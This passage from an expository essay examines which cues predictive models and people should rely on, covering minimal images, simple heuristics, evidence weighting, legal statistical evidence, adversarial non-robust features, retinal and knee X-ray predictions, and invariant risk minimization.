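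In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) cropped 36 kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view and tested more than 4,000 people on them. Cropping a minimal clip once more reduced human accuracy by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action. The confidence of Side4Video, a video-recognition model, fell by at most 19 points and rose slightly for some actions. People depended heavily on seeing the active hand and the object it was handling, while the model relied more on the surroundings.

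The model's small drops are weak evidence that it copes better with missing information. In the researchers' worked example, 59% of people recognized the minimal clips of one action, while the model's confidence was above a threshold of only about 0.15 for the same share of clips, so it had little room to fall. For the action "serve", the average change was zero with almost no variation, most likely because the model had already failed on the minimal clips.

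In experiments, people recognize objects in sparse pictures better than most models do, but the gap depends heavily on training. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of everyday objects into short fragments and removed some of them. People who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 12 categories were right half the time with 35% of the fragments. Most of the 1,038 networks scored barely above the 8% expected by chance, even after the researchers fitted a simple classifier to 120 fragmented examples. But GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human accuracy without this step. Across the networks, accuracy correlated strongly with the number of training images (0.81) and depended much less on the network's design. So the ability to recognize an object from a few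 fragments may come largely from experience.

Experience also changes how much evidence a person needs. In *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*, Casile, Cordier and colleagues showed some of Ullman and colleagues' images to 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients first saw patches just too small to recognize, then the minimal images, then the whole objects. When they saw the same too-small patches again, they recognized them almost as often as the minimal images.

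Under Bayes' rule, the patches carried the same evidence as before, but the patients' prior odds were different. Each block of the experiment contained only two kinds of object, so by the end of it a patient had two likely answers in mind. Making one of 1,000 equally likely objects more probable than not takes a likelihood ratio above 999, while any ratio above 1 is enough when there are only two. The share of a picture that people need therefore depends on what they already know and how many answers they are considering, so it can't serve as a fixed standard for judging a model.

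### Deciding on a single fact

A picture doesn't come with a list of its cues, so these experiments reveal little about how people choose among cues or when they stop looking. Psychologists have studied that with questions of fact. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, considered how people judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants, and proposed a rule called take-the-best:

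1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, recall the most valid cue for each city.
3. If you know that one city has the cue and don't know that the other has it too, stop and choose the first.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next most valid cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

A cue's validity is how often the city that has it is the larger one, among pairs in which only one city has it. Having a soccer team in the top league has a validity of 87%. Being the national capital has a validity of 100%, but it distinguishes the cities in only 2% of pairs. The rule never adds cues up, so once a cue has settled the choice, no number of less valid cues can reverse it.

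This looks reckless, but under one condition it gives exactly the same answers as a weighted sum of all the cues. Give each cue a positive weight, order the cues from the heaviest to the lightest, and score each city by adding the weights of the cues it has. The condition is that every weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it:

w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ, w₂ > w₃ + … + wₙ, and so on.

Suppose the weights are 4, 2 and 1. City A has only the first cue, and city B has the other two. Take-the-best chooses A at the first cue, and so does the sum, by 4 to 3. The later cues can't outweigh the first because they add up to only 3. If the first cue doesn't separate the cities, the second decides in the same way, since 2 is more than 1. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the condition fails. Take-the-best still chooses A, but the sum favors B by 5 to 4.

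If the cues are independent given the answer, a cue with validity v multiplies the odds by v/(1 − v). The logarithm of that ratio can serve as the cue's weight, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 (in logarithms to base 2) correspond to ratios of 16, 4 and 2, or validities of about 94%, 80% and 67%. In the example, the odds in favor of A are 16/(4 × 2), or 2 to 1. Take-the-best makes the right choice because the ignored cues cannot outweigh the first, but they do lower the probability that A is correct to 67%, so a person who stopped at the first cue and felt 94% sure would be badly overconfident.

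The German cities do not meet the condition if one treats their cues as independent. Having hosted an exposition has a validity of 91%, or odds of about 10 to 1. A soccer team (87%) and a stop on the Intercity rail network (78%) together give odds of about 24 to 1, so they should outweigh it. Take-the-best still did well when Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and tested them on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest cities. It matched or beat five methods that combine all the cues, including multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the weights that best fit a set of data.

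### Why ignoring cues can help

The German contest tested how well each method fits known data, because the regression weights and the order of the cues both came from the cities in the test. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) also tested prediction in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*. They fitted each method to half of the cases in each of 20 real datasets, on subjects such as school dropout rates and the fertility of fish, and tested it on the other half.

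| Method | Cues used per decision | Accuracy on the cases used for fitting | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights for all cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but was the worst at predicting new ones, where its score was nine points lower. Take-the-best used less than a third as many cues, and its score dropped by four points.

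Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain such results by splitting a method's expected error on new cases into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a method's predictions over many possible training samples. Variance is how much those predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is what no method could predict. Regression has low bias because it can fit any set of weights, but it has to estimate them all at once, and the estimates vary widely between small samples. If two cues nearly always occur together, the sample contains little information about how much weight each should get. One sample might produce weights of 5 and −3, and the next might produce 1 and 1. The totals agree when both cues are present, but differ greatly in the rare case with only one. Take-the-best needs only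 the direction and order of the cues, which vary much less between samples. It has more bias as a result, but with few data the reduction in variance can more than make up for it. Equal weights also beat regression on new cases while using every cue, so much of the advantage must come from estimating fewer quantities rather than from using fewer cues.

Critics reply that plain regression was a weak comparison. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) built a family of regression models with an adjustable prior, an initial assumption that pulls the weights toward a simple pattern. The model is ordinary regression when there is no pull, but when the pull is infinitely strong it makes the same choices as take-the-best or equal weights, depending on the pattern. Models between these extremes predicted best in all their simulations. Giving the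 lesser cues a little weight can therefore work better than discarding them. Using few cues is still better than weighing many badly, which is the usual risk when data are scarce.

Another objection is that take-the-best is frugal only at the moment of decision, after someone has done a lot of work to learn the order of the cues. Juslin and Persson pointed out in 2002 that working out the validities of nine cues over 3,403 pairs of cities takes 30,627 comparisons. The order is also specific to the cities it was learned from. Knowing whether a city has a team in the German soccer league, for example, doesn't help rank the cities of Texas. A person who decides on one cue may therefore be relying on a lot of past evidence about that cue, and the quality of the decision depends on how relevant that evidence is to the new case.

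### Strong impressions from small samples

People are less reliable at judging how much a piece of evidence is worth. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Griffin and Tversky found that people attend too much to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength, and how well the writer knows the candidate is weight.

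In one of their experiments, participants learned that a coin, when spun, lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. They then saw the results of some spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favored heads. If both sides are equally likely to be the favored one at the start, h heads and t tails give

odds that the coin favors heads = (0.6/0.4)^(h − t) = 1.5^(h − t)

Three heads in three spins give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Nineteen heads in 33 spins give 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%, but people were more confident after the three heads. The exponent is the number of spins times the proportional margin, which is the lead of heads over tails divided by the number of spins. Doubling either should therefore have the same effect, but participants' confidence followed the proportional margin much more closely than the number of spins.

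The participants made an error only if they accepted the figure of 60%. Someone who ignored it and considered every degree of bias equally likely would be right to be more confident after three heads in three spins (94%) than after 19 in 33 (about 80%). Some participants may have reasoned soundly from that assumption. Even so, Griffin and Tversky found the same pattern in other kinds of judgment, and it explains why people can be both overconfident and underconfident. They are too sure when evidence is extreme but sparse, and not sure enough when it is moderate but plentiful. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) studied the question in laboratory markets in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, where the strength and weight of information affected prices and wealth as well as traders' confidence. A model trained to be as confident as people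 are would be liable to make the same errors.

### Bare statistics in court

Courts sometimes reject evidence that would be sufficient on probability alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. There are no tickets or witnesses, and the organizer sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The probability that this person did not pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. Still, almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to find against the spectator. If that probability were enough, the organizer could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

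A low probability is only part of the problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company runs 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the eyewitness testimony but are usually reluctant to rely on the market share, although the two seem to support the same conclusion equally well. Enoch and Fisher observe in *The Case for Sensitivity* that courts don't always follow this pattern.

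Enoch and colleagues attribute the difference to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness probably would not have said it was a Blue Bus, and the court would not have believed it was one. But Blue Bus's market share would still have been 70%. Similarly, the count of 499 payments would have been almost the same if this particular spectator had paid.

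The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays fails the same test. If a patient at Mount Sinai had been healthy, the token would still have been in the picture, and a model that relied on it would still have raised its estimate of the chance of pneumonia. A cloudy patch in the lung, by contrast, would probably not have been there. Sensitivity thus gives some basis for the feeling that certain cues are about the case at hand and others only about the group it belongs to, even when both predict well.

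Sensitivity is too strict as a general requirement on good inference, though. In a counterexample from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, a person drops a bag of trash down a chute in an apartment building and believes, a moment later, that it has reached the basement. The belief is reasonable, yet the person would have held it even if the bag had caught on something on the way down. Many sound predictions from experience are insensitive in the same way. A court or hospital that refused to act on any of them would also make more mistakes. Relying on eyewitnesses who are right 70% of the time leads to about 300 errors in 1,000 cases, while relying on an insensitive statistic that is right 95% of the time leads to about 50.

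Enoch and colleagues accept much of this. They doubt that the law should care about knowledge for its own sake, a concern they return to in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, where they call it knowledge fetishism. They defend the courts by appealing to incentives instead. If a court would find against any spectator based on the attendance figures, paying for a seat would barely protect a person from being sued, so people would have less reason to pay. A witness who can tell payers from gatecrashers preserves that reason. The argument has little force for pneumonia, because patients don't choose whether to have it based on how a hospital reads its X-rays. It has more force for decisions that people can anticipate, such as whether a lender will give them credit. If the lender judges applicants only by neighborhood, paying bills on time doesn't help them get credit.

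## Predictive signals that people cannot see

Human habits are a poor standard for how much evidence a model should need, and they may be no better for deciding which cues it should use. People ignore some cues because they have learned that those cues mislead, and others because they cannot perceive them. Since nobody can judge an imperceptible cue by looking at it, researchers have to test whether it predicts anything, and then whether the prediction holds for a reason that will last.

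### Training on images that look mislabeled

The best-known test came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a famous case in which a change too small for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers blamed such errors on chance patterns that a network had picked up from its training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the alterations change cues that really predict the class.

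Their definitions treat a cue as a number f(x) computed from an image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a cue is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all images. It is robust if this stays true after the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

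Suppose the shape of an animal's ears scores 0.8 on the first measure, and no permitted change can shift that score by more than 0.1. The score can't fall below 0.7, so the shape is a robust feature. Suppose also that a faint texture scores 0.3, and a permitted change can lower that score by 0.5. The score then falls to −0.2, and the texture points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a cue a useful, non-robust feature.

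To find out whether real photographs contain such features, they ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train a network on the normal images.
2. Assign every training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, cats become deer and deer become dogs).
3. Alter the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
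4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
6. Test the new network on normal images with their correct labels.

The alterations in step 3 would change each color value by less than 1% of its range if spread evenly over an image. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, though in the random version a few images get their correct label by chance. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

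| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence because, under a fixed rule, the visible cues lead to the wrong label. Every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", so a network that learned what cats look like would call a normal cat a deer. The images labeled "cat" show some other animal or object, and only the faint pattern from step 3 connects them to cats. On normal photographs, where the two kinds of cue conflict, the network followed the faint ones often enough to reach 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

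This design avoids the leak that weakened the experiments on unreadable pixel subsets, because nobody altered the test images. If the new network classifies them correctly, the cues it learned must occur in ordinary photographs.

### Replications and objections

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine the result. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two of the researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were initially skeptical and each reproduced the central experiment from scratch. Everyone who tried to replicate the experiment succeeded, and the objections were about how to interpret the result.

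Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that visible features explain part of the result with random targets. Random labels remove any link between what an image shows and its label, but the alteration also shifts the robust, visible features slightly toward the target, and a network can learn from that shift because it is consistent. A simple classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images. After training on the fixed-rule images it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so this leak cannot account for the 43.7% accuracy obtained with those images.

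Wallace (2019) argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the alterations are unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right on 63.1% of test images, and had it label the training set. Wallace then trained a second network only on the 18,768 images the first had mislabeled, without altering them. The second network scored 49.7% on normal test images. Wallace interprets the experiment as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, since even a wrong label reveals something about the model that produced it. For instance, if the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the second can learn to associate frogs with green backgrounds.

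In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept most of this but reply that distillation can only pass on what the first network had learned. If that network's faint cues had been chance patterns, a network that copied them would have failed on new photographs. The reply is persuasive, partly because of an experiment by another critic.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for image alterations that fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. Ordinary adversarial examples often fool other networks too. In Nakkiran's tests, they transferred to a newly trained network in 52% or 83% of cases, depending on how the size of the change was limited, while the specially built ones transferred in less than 2%. A network trained on the special images, relabeled by a fixed rule, scored below 3% on normal photographs.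 The labels on these images matched the first network's predictions, as they do with ordinary adversarial examples, so distillation alone isn't enough for a network to do well on normal photographs. The alterations also have to involve cues that are useful on real images.

Some adversarial examples therefore exploit useful features, and others do not. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed only that the first kind exists, and that claim has survived. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the second kind adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular trained network.

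It is less clear what the useful but fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Others may lie in detail too fine for people to notice. In one experiment, networks were given only the finest detail of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images looked plain gray to people, but the networks still classified half of them correctly among 1,000 classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more skeptical. If these features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to build a good general description of images from them alone, but they were of little use to methods that learn without labels. They seem to help with little beyond the classification task that produced them.

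### Signal, noise and artifact

A cue can predict the right class in new photographs without being a property of the objects in them. Buckner argues that the debate had treated signal and noise as the only options and overlooked artifacts, patterns that arise when a method of observation or processing interacts with its input. The bright spots of lens flare, for example, give information about the light's position and strength, but their shape depends on the lens, and nothing in the scene looks like them. Photographers know where flare comes from, so they don't mistake it for part of the scene.

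Human perception has artifacts too. While working in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one forest, probably because sunlight flickered between the trees. The jagged pattern of the migraine perfectly predicted that Buckner was in that forest, even though the pattern was not part of the forest.

The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is a more exact case. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots the new level before settling. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but does not remove it. The overshoot is a good guide to when the signal jumped, but not to how high it went. It could help someone time heartbeats, but could seriously mislead someone measuring the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker.

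Whether to rely on an artifact thus depends on the purpose and on knowing how the artifact arises. For example, image-generating networks used to leave faint checkerboards in their pictures, until researchers traced these to the spacing of one operation in the network and could remove them. Nobody has traced non-robust features in this way, and Buckner leaves open whether they are artifacts at all. Buckner proposes classifying them, finding out which design choices produce them, and checking whether different methods detect the same ones. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh 2019) had already begun the classification. It describes one type in which many weak cues add up to a useful one, and another in which a good cue is mixed with a useless and fragile one. Buckner sees no reason for science to keep features of the second type, since the good cue alone would be enough.

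Some evidence already exists on whether different methods agree. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images, as one would expect if the designs all picked up similar cues. This counts against a quirk of one network. It hardly counts against an artifact in Buckner's sense, because the designs process images in similar ways and could share a by-product, much as cameras of different makes can all produce lens flare.

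Whether a pattern is a by-product of processing or a feature of the object matters less for pure prediction than Buckner's examples suggest. A by-product can be as stable a cue as any other while the network and the kind of photograph stay the same. But it carries the added risk that someone will mistake it for a discovery about the object.

### Whether only robust features count

Accepting only robust features would avoid these uncertainties, and it is sensible where someone may tamper with the input. Stickers placed on a stop sign by researchers made a recognition system classify it as a yield sign, and a car shouldn't depend on cues that a vandal can reverse. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging alterations of its images, reduces its reliance on such cues.

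The robustness requirement does not work as a general rule for good inference. The metal token in the chest X-rays could easily count as robust, because it is large and imperceptible changes to the pixels would not hide it, yet it provides no information about a patient's lungs. Adversarial training also does not protect a network against every kind of change. In one set of tests, it reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. In the Distill discussion, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argue that small alterations are only one of many ways the data can change, and that researchers need a broader notion of robustness.

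Nakkiran adds that the fragility may lie in the network rather than in the cue. In a toy task, the images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth of the training labels were wrong. The cue is robust, since a simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). But a standard network that had memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

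A related proposal is to trust only the cues that people find natural. Buckner traces the idea to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", so the evidence alone doesn't explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice properties that had helped their ancestors predict things. His answer is a reason to trust human perception where it has a good record, but not to dismiss cues that people can't perceive. Many birds have an extra type of color receptor and can see contrasts in each other's feathers where people see only a uniform dark color. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might never understand the birds' courtship.

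### Telling sex from the retina

In some medical cases, the hidden signal matters and researchers can check the prediction against a known fact. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks scored 0.97 at telling men from women, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), they cannot do it themselves at better than chance.

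Three years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) objected in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Others have since replicated it. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports that new networks scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Poplin and colleagues also used UK Biobank, so this replication confirms the finding without extending it to a new population.

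Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. They trained a model on 175,825 UK Biobank photographs, then tried it on photographs from elsewhere. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, according to a review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. The drop suggests the model had partly learned something specific to UK Biobank's images or participants. But 78.6% is still far above chance, and this outside test is the best reason to believe the signal is real.

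No one yet knows which features of a retinal photograph let models predict sex. Doctors who examined Poplin and colleagues' heatmaps for sex judged that the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was highlighted in 78% of the heatmaps, the blood vessels in 71%, and nonspecific features in 50%. Results from Korot and colleagues' model pointed to the fovea, where vision is sharpest, while another group's pointed to the optic disc. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive, even with heatmaps and quantitative analysis.

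This ignorance does little harm when the network is predicting sex, because anyone can check the answer against the patient's record. For the same reason, the prediction is of little direct use to a doctor. But it complicates other findings from the retina. Poplin and colleagues' networks also estimated blood pressure, which differs between men and women and rises with age. A network that seems to detect blood pressure in the retina may therefore partly be detecting age and sex, which the doctor already knows. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) investigated this problem with images from 3,000 people in Qatar.

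### Finding pain in a knee X-ray

The same problem arose with race in a study of knee pain. In the United States, Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, report more knee pain than other patients. The difference remains among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard rating, from 0 to 4, of the damage visible in an X-ray. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may miss some of the damage.

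In 2021, American researchers published a test of the two explanations. Instead of training a network to reproduce the radiologists' grades, they trained it mainly to predict how much pain the patients themselves reported. They used 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients for training and development, and tested the network on 11,320 observations of 1,295 others. They then fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × severity

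in which b is the racial gap that remains between patients with equally severe damage. They did this once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction.

| Measure of severity | Remaining racial gap, on a 100-point pain scale | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

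The network would also shrink the gap if it merely recognized Black patients from their X-rays and predicted more pain for them. It predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among other patients separately, so it had learned more than race, but recognizing race could still account for part of the 43%. A version the researchers trained without any Black patients provides a better check, because it could hardly have learned to associate being Black with pain. It still reduced the gap by roughly 20%, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse groups reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade did. The researchers credit the difference to what a network can learn from more varied knees, although recognizing race could have contributed.

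The signal also held up across hospitals. When the researchers trained the network at four of the study's five sites and tested it at the fifth, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those with worse predictions were more likely to be in severe pain later. But all five sites belonged to one research project, and the researchers call for tests on independent populations. The network also accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

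The researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network uses. Its heatmaps highlighted the joint and the area around it, where one would expect to see damage. But its predictions were just as closely related to pain after the researchers controlled for 19 features that radiologists already score, so the network appears to detect something not among them.

Replacing the grade with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for joint replacement from 11% to 22%. An accurate prediction doesn't show that the damage the network detects causes these patients' pain, so it can't establish that the operation would relieve it.

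## Causes, effects and confounded cues

One response to such doubts is a stricter rule, under which a model may rely on a few cues only if they cause the answer. In practice, this rule forbids a great deal of good evidence and admits some that is unreliable. Its obvious appeal is that causes should keep their effects from one place to the next, whereas the metal token stops predicting pneumonia as soon as a hospital puts it on every patient.

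### Causes, symptoms and common causes

A cue can predict an answer because it causes the answer, because the answer causes it, or because some third factor causes both. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) sorted survey data that might predict diabetes by causal role. They treated past smoking as a cause, since it raises the risk of diabetes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects, since diabetes makes both more likely. Obesity is harder to place because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin therapy can also make patients gain weight.

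A cue is confounded when a third factor causes both the cue and the answer. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of storks and human births, which are correlated, plausibly because large countries have more of both. A count of storks can help predict births, but breeding more storks would not increase the number of births.

The causal rule is right to exclude storks if the aim is to raise the birth rate, but a confounded cue can work well when the aim is only to predict it. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a confounded link can be highly stable when natural processes connect the third factor to both the cue and the answer, and mentions the search for biomarkers, the measurable signs of a disease in the body. The knee X-rays may be another example. The picture does not cause the pain, so if the network has found something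 real, it is probably damage that both shows up in the picture and causes the pain.

### Predicting causes from their effects

Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction causal when a model infers an effect from its cause, and anticausal when it infers a cause from its effect. If the input X causes the answer Y, then P(Y | X) describes the mechanism that produces Y, and there is no reason for it to change just because some values of X become more common. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The basic machinery is probably much the same across species, even though their genomes differ.

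If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

so the right prediction also depends on how common Y is. A symptom like the earlier medical cue keeps its likelihood ratio of 100 wherever the disease produces it in the same way, but the probability of disease given the symptom varies from place to place:

| Share of patients with the disease | Probability of disease given the symptom |
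|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 96% |

A model trained where 5% of patients are ill would greatly overestimate the probability of illness where only 1% are. Keeping the likelihood ratio and changing the prior odds corrects this, and requires only an estimate of how common the disease is in the new place. The metal token is harder to correct for because its likelihood ratio also changes from place to place.

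Diagnosis and perception both rely heavily on effects. An animal causes the pattern of light that reaches a camera, and a person's intention to write a 7 causes the marks that a program uses to recognize the digit. A model restricted to causes would have to diagnose pneumonia from facts such as age and exposure to infection, without looking at the lungs. Even a complete list of such causes would rarely settle whether a particular person is ill.

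Whether a task is anticausal also depends on what the label records. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) includes a dialogue in which one student argues that classifying photographs is a causal task, because the labels are human judgments caused by the pixels. The other student replies that the label for an X-ray might instead come from a tumor biopsy. By this reasoning, a network that copies radiologists' grades of a knee X-ray makes a causal prediction. A network that predicts the patient's pain from the same X-ray does not, but it detected something the radiologists had missed.

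### Stability as a weaker requirement

A developer can also look for stable cues without working out what causes what. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the training data come from several known settings, such as different hospitals or countries. In their example, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another's. This difference suggests that the background is an unreliable cue, whereas a cow's shape is equally informative in both countries. Developers usually shuffle their data together before training, which destroys this information.

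Their method, invariant risk minimization, divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Write R₁, R₂ and so on for the model's average error in each setting. Training searches for the Φ and w that minimize

R₁(w, Φ) + R₂(w, Φ) + …

on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every setting separately. If Φ includes the background, the best classifier for the first country gives the background less weight than the best one for the second, so no single w meets the condition. Removing the background from Φ resolves the conflict.

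The condition is hard to compute, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty and minimizes the sum, over all settings, of

error + λ × (slope of the error)²

The slope measures how quickly the error in that setting would change if one scaled all the model's outputs up or down slightly. It is zero when the outputs are at the best scale for that setting. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

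Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits they had colored red or green. The label was whether the digit was 0–4 or 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. Color matched the label 80% of the time in one training setting and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test setting.

| Method | Accuracy in training settings | Accuracy in test setting |
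|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The invariant model came within about six points of a model given no color information, but it lost almost 17 points in the training settings.

The cost of excluding an unstable cue can be far greater. In another of their examples, X₁ causes Y, which in turn causes X₂:

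Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

In the two training settings, σ² is 10 and 20. The best prediction from both cues is (X₁ + σ²X₂)/(σ² + 1), which gives the effect X₂ about 91% of the weight in the first setting and 95% in the second. Because the weights differ, the invariant rule discards X₂ and predicts that Y equals X₁. This rule still works if a fault replaces every value of X₂ with a million. But its average squared errors in the training settings are 10 and 20, which are 11 and 21 times the errors of the best rules that use both cues. Discarding X₂ is therefore worthwhile only if there is a real danger that it will fail.

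Requiring a cue to be invariant is weaker than requiring it to be a cause, because effects and confounded cues also qualify if their relationship to the answer stays the same across settings. How much weaker depends on the range of settings. Arjovsky and colleagues explain that if the settings include every possible interference with the inputs, the only invariant rule is one based on the direct causes of the answer. Any symptom of a disease would fail in some imaginable setting, such as a hospital where a broken machine gives every patient the same reading. But a developer only has to allow for changes that might plausibly happen, and many symptoms remain reliable under those.

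### Where invariant risk minimization fails

When there are few training settings, unstable cues can look stable. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that, for a simple linear model, invariant risk minimization reliably excludes unstable features only if there are more training settings than unstable features. Otherwise, the solution that scores best on the method's objective uses some unstable features.

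A combination of unstable cues can look stable because their changes cancel out. Suppose measurement A averages +1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones at one hospital, and +3 and −3 at another. Measurement B averages +3 and −3 at the first hospital, and +1 and −1 at the second. If the random scatter is the same throughout, A + B averages +4 in the sick and −4 in the healthy at both hospitals. The sum looks stable although neither measurement is, and at a third hospital where both measurements were reversed, it would be higher in healthy patients than in sick ones. Two training settings were enough for the colored digits, which have a single unstable cue, but an ordinary photograph may have thousands.

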